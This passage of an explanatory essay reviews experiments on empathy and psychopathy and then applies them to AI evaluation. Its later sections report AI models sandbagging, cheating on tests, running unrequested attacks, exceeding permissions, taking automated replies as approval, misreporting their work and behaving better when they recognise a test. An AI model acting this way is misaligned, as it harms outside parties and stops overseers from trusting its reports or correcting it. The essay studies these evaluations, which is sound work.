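Telling the boys to look at the eyes is similar to making participants look at the injury, and the result appears to support the attention view. But the boys only had to name the emotion, and someone can learn that wide eyes mean fear without feeling anything. The experiment therefore tested cognitive empathy and did not show whether the boys' emotional gain was normal.

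The result also fits Newman's version of the attention view less well than it seems to. That version is about missing things outside a goal, but the boys had to name the emotion in every round, so other people's feelings were their goal even when they looked freely. Those with strong callous traits still missed fear, so their problem seems to have been a poor habit of looking.

Two follow-ups suggest that the habit is real. *Reduced eye gaze explains "fear blindness" in childhood psychopathic traits* (2008) reports that young people with high psychopathic traits paid less attention to other people's eyes. Within this group, the more often someone looked at the eyes first, the better they recognised fear (a correlation of 0.50). *Love, eye contact and the developmental origins of empathy v. psychopathy* (2012) reports that children with callous traits also made less eye contact with their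 mothers. The children's eye contact was not linked to their mothers' harsh parenting or feelings towards them, so the reduced eye contact was probably not just a reaction to a cold mother.

Later work is mixed on whether directing a child's gaze helps. Carter Leno, Pickard and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between emotion recognition and autistic and callous‐unemotional traits*, tested 171 young people, many of them autistic, with and without a cue towards the eyes. According to *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, the cue improved recognition of fear in those with high callous traits, but not of other emotions.

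Ivanova-Serokhvostova, Fanti and colleagues (2024), in *Do Children with High Callous-Unemotional Traits Have Attentional Deficits to Emotional Stimuli?*, gave an adapted version of Dadds's task to 52 boys whom doctors had referred to Barcelona clinics for conduct problems. An eye tracker recorded where the boys looked. Those with high callous traits named emotions as accurately as the others, but the 13 boys whom clinicians had rated as clearly callous looked at the eyes much less (1.21 standard deviations), even when the researchers told them to look there.

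In this experiment, the instruction didn't bring their attention up to the others' level, and their weaker attention didn't make them worse at naming emotions. The task may have been too easy to show a difference, since the boys named fear correctly about 83 per cent of the time even when looking freely. All the boys had conduct problems, so the study had no comparison group of children without them. Ivanova-Serokhvostova and colleagues suggest that changing how such children look at faces may take rewarded practice as well as an instruction.

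Sebastian et al. (2013) came closer to measuring feeling. They scanned children with conduct problems to see whether focusing on the eyes of fearful faces would raise the amygdala's response. According to *Reflexive Gaze Shifts and Fear Recognition Deficits in Children with Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Muñoz Centifanti, Stickle and colleagues, 2021), a blue dot flashed on the face drew attention to the eyes but did not activate the amygdala in antisocial young people with high callous traits. If the dot did hold their attention, the affective-deficit view predicts this result, but it is still only indirect evidence of what the children felt.

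### Does the effect last?

The improvement in Dadds's experiments disappeared once the instruction ended. Muñoz Centifanti and colleagues suggest that the children may not have realised that looking at the eyes was useful, may not have been motivated to do it, or may have forgotten. All three explanations fit this result, so it can't show which is correct.

In a pilot study, 34 teenagers in an American juvenile detention centre were told to look at people's eyes, half of them repeatedly and half only once. The gains in recognising fear lasted for weeks after the repeated instruction ended. This suggests that looking at the eyes can become a habit with practice, though each group had only 17 teenagers. Those with the strongest callous traits changed most, but this may be because they started out worst and had the most room to improve.

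Before this, Muñoz Centifanti and colleagues had tested whether children with callous traits fail to look automatically at people's eyes. They showed faces to 73 pupils in English special schools for 150 milliseconds, too briefly for the pupils to look around. They positioned each face so that the pupil's gaze landed on either the eyes or the mouth, and an eye tracker recorded where the pupil looked next.

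Callous traits were not significantly linked to how often pupils shifted their gaze from the mouth to the eyes of fearful faces. The 30 pupils with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, whom the researchers classed as having impulsivity and conduct problems, made this shift less often than the rest (a difference of 0.63 standard deviations). However, pupils with stronger callous traits had more trouble recognising fear.

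According to the paper's abstract, personality affects how people use information from other people's eyes, which in turn affects how well they recognise fear. The results from the schools don't support this, because how often students moved their gaze to the eyes was almost unrelated to how well they recognised fear (a correlation of 0.05). Failing to look at the eyes and failing to recognise fear seem instead to be partly separate problems that go with different traits.

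### Attention without intention

An experiment on learning in adults came close to separating attention from effort. *Emotional Learning and Psychopathic Personality Traits* (Esser and Eisenbarth, 2022) varied whether people focused on emotional information and whether they intended to learn from it. People with high total scores for psychopathic traits learned normally. People who scored high on coldheartedness learned less from the emotional information when they were not trying to learn, even if they were attending to it. This difference disappeared when they learned on purpose.

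In the model, this matches a response of 0.45 when a person attends without trying and 0.9 when he tries. Esser and Eisenbarth also conclude that coldhearted people can compensate for weak emotional processing through deliberate effort. The result is hard to explain with the attention view because attention alone did not restore normal learning. However, the experiment did not measure empathy, and the effect appeared for one trait but not for the total score, which makes a chance result more likely.

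Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, used a related design with 60 male offenders in Germany. The men read dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, and then saw emotional faces. Sometimes they guessed whether their victim was a man or a woman, and sometimes they said what emotion they had probably caused in the victim. Only the second question made the emotion relevant.

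The four parts of the PCL-R (interpersonal, emotional, lifestyle and antisocial) had different links with the men's decisions depending on the question, which supports testing the parts separately. But asking a man what emotion he caused directs his attention to the victim and also makes him reason about her feelings, so the experiment can't separate the attention view from the affective-deficit view. It also measured choices in imaginary dilemmas, which may not reflect how much the men felt for the victims.

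### Changing what empathy is worth

In her 2021 thesis, Groat measured how accurately people judge what someone else feels, and varied their reasons for judging well. Two of the studies, with participants from the general public, varied how socially close the other person was to them. People with higher psychopathic traits were less accurate about those closest to them. On the motivation view, we would expect the opposite, because people usually have more to gain from understanding someone close.

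Groat then gave students an implicit motive to empathise. They had to detect lies, and reading the other person's emotions would help, but nobody directly asked them to empathise. Groat expected students with higher psychopathic traits to do better when emotions were useful, but they did worse. In a further study, some students were explicitly told to increase their empathy. Psychopathic traits affected accuracy under the implicit motive but not under the explicit one.

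Groat thinks the results support motivational accounts because empathic responses varied with the person and the context, although she describes the overall support for her hypotheses as mixed. This variation is weak support, since the other two views also predict that responses will change with the situation. Only the motivation view predicts that empathy will increase when it is useful, but in this study higher psychopathic traits went with lower accuracy.

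One explanation, from the attention view, is that the students were so focused on catching the liar that they missed the feelings that would have helped them. Supporters of the affective-deficit view could say that students with weak feelings make up for them only when someone asks. The motivation view could still hold if the students didn't care much about catching liars in an experiment, but researchers would have needed to check separately whether the task mattered to them, for example by paying for correct answers.

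Such a check requires a measure of what other people are worth to someone. In *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, 288 adults with very high scores on a psychopathy questionnaire and 427 others did a social discounting task with real people they had named, at distances from 1 (the closest person in their life) to 100 (a stranger). They chose, for example, between keeping $155 and splitting $150 equally with that person. The researchers fitted the results to a curve:

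v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

In this formula, v is how much someone would give up for a person at distance N, V₀ is the starting value, and k is how fast the value falls with distance. If V₀ is $80, a participant with a k of 0.02 would give up $40 for someone at distance 50, while one with a k of 0.1 would give up about $13. (These values of k are invented.) Generosity fell more steeply with distance in participants with higher psychopathy scores, and this partly accounted for their greater antisocial behaviour.

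Experimenters could use each participant's curve to pick people who matter a lot or very little to him, then measure how he responds to their pain without telling him to empathise. But the curve doesn't show why others matter less to him. He may value them less because he feels little when they suffer, as the affective-deficit view would suggest.

### Working for someone else

Experiments can measure how much people value others by the effort they will make for them, as well as by the money they will give up. A participant might choose between resting for a small reward and working harder for a larger one, with the reward going either to himself or to somebody else. Lockwood, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Individual differences in empathy are associated with apathy-motivation*, cite evidence that psychopathic traits in the general population are associated with the degree to which effort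 lowers the value of rewards for others compared with rewards for oneself.

Most people work less willingly for others than for themselves. In *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* (2026), participants took longer to exert effort for someone else and disliked the task more as it got harder. Researchers therefore have to test whether the gap between working for oneself and working for others differs between people who score high and low on psychopathy.

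What people work for also matters. *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* reports that people were as willing to exert physical effort to reduce a stranger's pain as their own. Sparing someone pain is closer to empathy than winning points for him. A test of the motivation view could measure whether high scorers will work to spare a stranger pain, and whether those who do also respond more strongly when they see him hurt.

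The emotional traits of psychopathy seem to matter most for prosocial behaviour. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* measured how reluctant people were to harm others and how hard they would work to benefit them. People with stronger emotional traits of psychopathy showed less of this behaviour, and none of the other psychiatric traits had such a link after the researchers accounted for overlap between traits.

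This could support either the motivation view or the affective-deficit view, and Lockwood and colleagues' main finding suggests why the two are hard to separate. They gave 378 healthy people, and then 198 more, questionnaires on empathy and motivation. Statements about sharing other people's feelings grouped with statements about one's own emotional sensitivity, such as "I feel awful if I say something insensitive". Cognitive empathy and the other kinds of motivation formed separate groups. So a questionnaire meant to measure emotional motivation may partly measure affective empathy, and researchers can't safely use one to explain the other.

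The model has the same problem. A man with low emotional gain has less reason to attend to others, so low gain and low attention would tend to occur together.

### What remains untested

No published experiment on psychopathy seems to have varied attention, incentives and instructions together, even in 2025 or 2026. Scheffer and colleagues tried to separate low motivation to empathise from low ability, but in patients with brain damage. A similar study of offenders could vary whether the task makes them look at a pictured injury, whether the injured person matters to them, and whether the experimenter asks them to empathise. Each offender could go through all eight combinations, with different pictures in each.

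The experiments that came closest to testing the table's predictions mostly used children or students. Sebastian et al. directed attention and measured an emotional brain response, but in children. Groat changed incentives and added an explicit instruction, but measured how accurately participants judged feelings, which people can do without sharing those feelings. Muñoz Centifanti and colleagues measured whether an effect lasted, but the effect was on naming fear. None of these experiments added a memory load, which is the most direct way to find out whether people with psychopathy empathise on request by a more effortful route.

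### Different people, different explanations

The three views may each be right about some people. Suppose half of a group of high scorers have normal gain and poor attention, while the other half have a gain of 0.5. When a task makes them all look at the injury, the first half respond at 0.9 and the second half at 0.45, so the group averages 0.675. If everyone had a gain of 0.75 instead, the average would also be 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. An experimenter who looked only at the average might conclude that everyone has a mildly reduced gain, when half the group have normal gain.

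There is some evidence for such differences. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, men with higher scores on Factor 1, the interpersonal and emotional traits, reported less empathic concern. Higher scores on Factor 2, the lifestyle and antisocial traits, were associated with less perspective taking once the researchers accounted for the overlap between the two kinds of empathy. In the English schools, impulsive pupils moved their gaze to the eyes less often, and callous pupils were more likely to misread fear.

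In the shock experiments, attention made as much difference for men with high Factor 1 scores as for men with high total scores. That doesn't fit the idea that the affective-deficit view applies to callous people and the attention view to impulsive ones. A 2026 review, *Reduced contagious yawning in psychiatric disorders*, partly supports the idea. It concludes that inattention explains little of why people with psychopathic traits catch fewer yawns, and that weak emotional responsiveness explains more, though nearly all the studies tested people without a clinical diagnosis.

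Dividing people by anxiety level may work better. Some researchers think that primary (low-anxiety) psychopathy comes from inherited weaknesses in processing emotion, and that secondary (high-anxiety) psychopathy can develop after maltreatment or trauma. If so, the affective-deficit view might fit the primary kind. People with the secondary kind may feel emotions readily but have learned to shut out other people's feelings, which is closer to the motivation view.

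Kyranides, Fanti and colleagues (2019), in *In the eyes of the beholder*, designed an experiment that could test part of this idea, that callous people with low anxiety misread faces because they look in the wrong place. They followed teenagers in Cyprus into adulthood and selected 26 with callous traits, conduct problems and low anxiety, 19 with callous traits, conduct problems and high anxiety, and 35 with low scores on all three. Before each short clip of a face, an unexplained asterisk appeared near the position of the forehead, eyes or mouth. The researchers expected the cue to the eyes to help the low-anxiety callous group most. Ivanova-Serokhvostova and colleagues count this study among those that have not consistently found reduced attention to the eyes, so it gives the idea little support.

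Opposite effects can also cancel out when a study combines different kinds of people. Ivanova-Serokhvostova and colleagues describe a brain-scan study by Viding and colleagues that compared boys with conduct problems to ordinary boys. The amygdala response to fearful faces was weaker in those with strong callous traits and stronger in those without them.

To work out which explanation fits which person, researchers would have to measure how much each person gains from being asked to empathise. That is harder than comparing groups, because each person's gain is the difference between two imperfect scores. Suppose 65 per cent of the variation in scores in each condition reflects stable differences between people, about the same as for the task in which people chose between two decks of cards. If the scores in the two conditions also correlate at 0.5 and vary equally, the share of variation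 in gains that reflects stable differences is (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 30 per cent. Most of the measured differences in gain would then be noise, unless the researchers tested everyone many times.

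## Capability and propensity in AI systems

Researchers can seldom repeat a test often enough to measure how much more one person empathises when asked. Such repetition is easier with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It normally starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so evaluators can put it in the same situation hundreds of times, with and without an extra instruction. The Dutch researchers couldn't do this, because the offenders in their study had already seen the clips by the time they tried to empathise.

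AI evaluators also distinguish ability, which they usually call "capability", from propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes the same distinction. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested the propensity of four models to sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They also examined the models' ability and propensity to distinguish tests from real use.

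### Drawing out the best performance

A capability test is meant to find the most a system can do. In late 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built as its hardest hacking test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the evaluators gave each model the single objective of taking administrative control of part of the network, without telling it how. They also disabled the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

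Passing such a test shows that a model can do the task under those conditions, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the evaluators may not have drawn out its best performance. AISI treats even the successes as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could raise the results. In another evaluation, AISI found that agents could solve harder tasks when it raised the cap on their computing. GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore have got further with more help, just as an offender who responds weakly when he simply watches may respond strongly when asked to empathise.

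A model may also underperform on purpose, a propensity that hides its capabilities. Evaluators call this *sandbagging*. The testing company Apollo Research lists it on its *Scheming research* page among the behaviours it looked for in Meta's Muse Spark model in May 2026. To argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer has to rule out both poor testing and sandbagging.

Favourable conditions can also make a model look more capable than it would be elsewhere. No security team was defending the Zero Energy network, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The results are good evidence of hacking skill, but weaker evidence that the models could break into a well-defended company.

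### Counting what happens unasked

A propensity test measures how often a model does something nobody requested while doing ordinary work. In September 2026 AISI reported on simulations in which OpenAI's models could attack software outside the scope of their task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

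These figures count only completed attacks, so they depend on both propensity and capability. Suppose two models both attempt an attack in 40 per cent of runs. If one succeeds in 73 per cent of its attempts and the other in 16 per cent, their completion rates will be about 29 and 6 per cent, although their propensities are the same. GPT-6 Astra is clearly the better hacker of the two, as Zero Energy showed. AISI also found that it carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But we can't tell from the completion rates alone how much of the gap is due to propensity.

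Evaluators can avoid this problem by counting attempts. In July 2026, AISI did this for cheating, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

OpenAI's own measurements put the two models in the opposite order from AISI's simulations. OpenAI built a test based on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. With the usual safeguards removed, GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its permissions, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. OpenAI therefore described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope.

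Both results may be correct. OpenAI says it improved the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) at several stages of training, and such training may work best in situations that resemble known incidents. AISI tested a different situation. It says that past incidents are valuable for testing models, but that evaluators also need to spot failures that no earlier model has shown, and it calls how to do this an urgent and open question.

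The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol alone show how much the situation matters. The last row of the table comes from an incident in which agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. AISI reviewed the 122 runs and found actions beyond the scope of the test in 10 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in 35 of the 122 runs and one of these 10, and the other nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

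| What the evaluators counted | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Completed attacks outside the task's scope, in AISI's simulations | 6.3% |
| Attempts to cheat in AISI's cyber tests | 12.6% |
| Actions beyond its permissions, in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident | 48% |
| Runs with out-of-scope actions in the AISI incident | about 3% (1 of 35) |

To estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol oversteps in ordinary use, an evaluator would have to weight its rate in each kind of situation by how common that situation is, so none of these numbers alone is its overall propensity. Suppose a model oversteps 30 per cent of the time in a situation that makes up one in a thousand of its tasks, and 0.1 per cent of the time in all the others. Its overall rate is 0.001 × 0.30 + 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.13 per cent. The rare situation raises the overall rate by only about 0.03 percentage points,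 but it accounts for nearly a quarter of all incidents.

It takes many runs to show that a model almost never oversteps, because one that never does so in 100 runs could still have a true rate of about 3 per cent.

### Scoring a tendency

Capability tests often use a model from educational testing called *item response theory*, in which a person's chance of solving a problem rises with her ability and falls with the problem's difficulty. More ability never lowers that chance, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. For example, an investment adviser who takes wild risks will lose his clients' savings, and one who is afraid of all risk will leave the money in a current account.

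*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends item response theory to cover this. Each task has a range of suitable values for a tendency, with a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and performance drops off on either side. A simple curve of this kind is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b₁ − θ)) × 1 / (1 + e^(θ − b₂))

where P is the chance of success and θ is the strength of the system's tendency. If a task suits values from −2 to 2, a system at 0 has a 78 per cent chance of success, and one at 3 has a 27 per cent chance. Without an upper limit, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula turns into an ordinary ability curve.

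The paper tests four tendencies, including risk aversion and giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in performance. A system can therefore fail a test because of a tendency rather than a lack of skill. For example, a system that communicates very well but seldom manipulates people may do badly on a persuasion task.

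### When the context leaves something out

A woman tells an airline's chatbot that she missed her father's funeral because of a cancelled flight, and it sends her a link to the rebooking page. The airline then adds a line to the chatbot's instructions telling it to acknowledge customers' feelings, and the next bereaved passenger gets two kind sentences before the link. As with the offenders, a request changed the response, and each of the three views of psychopathy suggests a question about why.

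On the attention view, the model may have already learned to respond kindly, but the context failed to prompt it. Its training text contains many letters of condolence, but a conversation about flight numbers may not prompt anything like them. To test this, the airline could require the chatbot to record why each passenger was travelling, without asking it to be kind. If its replies then became kinder, making the death part of the task was enough.

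AISI tried something similar in its simulations. It gave GPT-6 Astra clearer instructions, which limited the task to a list of local systems, in case the model had misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Even so, according to Help Net Security, a few runs ended in a completed attack on a simulated target outside the list. Unclear instructions may have caused some of the attacks, but they can't have caused them all.

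GPT-6 Astra's requests for permission are further evidence against this explanation. It often asked before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. So the model that asked for permission most often also overstepped most often. Similarly, a swindler can pay close attention to a victim's fear and still take their money.

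A model's context can also contain false information. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Evaluators should check whether such behaviour stops when the model has the right information before treating it as a sign of a bad disposition.

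### Incentives and signs of being tested

The motivation view suggests testing whether behaviour changes with incentives. Nobody knows whether a language model wants anything, so "incentive" here means whatever its training rewarded or whatever a scenario offers or threatens. If the airline's developers rewarded the chatbot for closing conversations quickly, sympathy would have slowed it down. They could test this by rewarding a copy of the model for something else, such as customer satisfaction, and comparing how the two behave without the extra instruction.

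OpenAI met a version of this trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards persistence could plausibly produce both changes, but OpenAI had not yet established the cause.

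The scenarios in the AISI sabotage study varied the purpose of the research, the type of activity, the model's autonomy and whether it faced replacement. If a model behaves worse when someone threatens to replace it, its good behaviour elsewhere depends on the stakes.

A test has stakes, so a model that recognises one may behave differently. Evaluators call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on a method meant to reduce *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They trained two models to read and reason about anti-scheming rules before acting. OpenAI reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

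Both organisations warned that the models may have recognised the tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the models' increasing ability to recognise tests complicates the results. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced scheming.

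The fall in the measured rate could be misleading. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model acts covertly 13 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it comes to recognise 97 per cent of tests, its measured rate falls to 13 × 0.03, or about 0.4 per cent, though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. The training probably did improve the models to some extent, but we can't tell how much from the measured rates.

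Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise. In the AISI study, a coding agent worked in a simulated workplace, and none of the models could reliably distinguish records of its runs from records of real use. According to the study's abstract, which Daily AI News reproduced, two of Anthropic's models could still tell evaluation scenarios from real use when asked. The newer one, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, showed less of this awareness unprompted than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This resembles the gap between the instructed and passive conditions in people with psychopathy, except that here evaluators would prefer the model to lack the ability. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of unprompted remarks is only mildly reassuring.

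The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed similarly on most alignment tests. He argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. His concern is reasonable if models behave better when they recognise a test, but it depends on how much better they behave.

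### Imitation and the usual disposition

On the affective-deficit view, a prompted response may only imitate empathy. The airline's chatbot may write two kind sentences and then refuse a refund that bereaved passengers are entitled to, as it did before the new instruction. The airline should therefore check whether the chatbot's decisions change along with its wording. It should also test cases that the instruction doesn't mention, such as a passenger who is frightened rather than grieving, and see what happens when the instruction is removed.

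The anti-scheming training taught the models to reason explicitly about rules before acting, much as an offender on the affective-deficit view works out what another person must feel. This substitute can work well, but it may fail when nothing prompts the reasoning. In its cheating tests, AISI found that models often did not reason about the cheating in their *chain of thought*, the written working that a model produces before it answers. Evaluators could test whether good behaviour depends on explicit reasoning by limiting how much a model can reason before it acts, the equivalent of a memory load, and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

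Asking a model about its conduct is an unreliable way to learn how it behaves. AISI found that models did not reliably report cheating when asked about it, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A fuller test would be to ask a model whether a certain action is acceptable, then give a fresh copy of it a task in which that action would help. If the model condemns the action in 95 per cent of conversations but takes it in 20 per cent of tasks, its stated principles are a poor guide to its behaviour. A model's self-reports have the same weakness as answers to a psychopathy questionnaire, but evaluators can check them against a complete record of its actions.

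The "usual disposition" of a language model, though, is hard to identify. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* describes using *system prompts*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to shift its tendencies along a scale from −3 to +3. The same model will score differently when told to be cautious than when told to be bold, and giving it no instruction is just a third condition. Evaluators should therefore report the prompt along with the propensity.

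### Where the comparison with psychopathy breaks down

Someone might understandably compare a chatbot to a person with psychopathy, because it can write movingly about grief without any sign that it feels grief, it can be charming, and it may behave better when it seems to be under observation. A defender of the comparison could add that the chatbot's lack of feelings to suppress doesn't make things any better for a customer who loses her savings to its manipulation.

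The comparison with psychopathy is a reasonable warning not to mistake fluent sympathy for concern, but it fails as an explanation, mainly because researchers know less about whether AI systems feel anything. The Dutch researchers looked at brain regions that had responded when they touched or slapped the offenders. They had good reason to think that an offender felt the slap, so they could compare his response to it with his response to other people's pain. Researchers can also record activity inside a language model, but they have no case in which they know that it feels pain, so they can't tell whether a pattern that appears when it writes about someone else's pain is anything like sharing it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like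 qualities*. He also wants an aligned AI to act "with love for humanity", which a system could perhaps do without feeling any love.

An instruction also affects a model differently than a person. When an experimenter asks an offender to empathise, he is still the same man with the same history, so any response he has is evidence about him. A prompt may instead change the character that a model plays. The same model can write as a kind hospice nurse in one conversation and a threatening loan shark in the next, and neither character is better evidence of what the model is "really like". Developers train a model to play one character by default, so evaluators have good reason to test that character most thoroughly, but the model can still play many others.

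Psychopathy is also a pattern of traits that tend to occur together in people, so a rater who knows that a man is callous can make a fair guess about some of his other traits. The PCL-R covers a person's whole life, including early behavioural problems and living off others. A model has no childhood, and there is little reason to expect its faults to cluster as a person's do. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, became less honest about its work and worse at respecting limits but more diligent at finishing tasks, whereas the PCL-R counts irresponsibility as a sign of psychopathy.

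The swindler cheats the widow because he wants her money, whereas a model that cheats, as AISI defines it, breaks the rules to achieve a goal that somebody gave it. This is closer to the robber in the attention view, who is thinking only about the till, than to a predator who enjoys deceiving people. But even that comparison may assume too much, because the robber has fears and wishes of his own, even if he doesn't notice them, and nobody knows whether a model has any.
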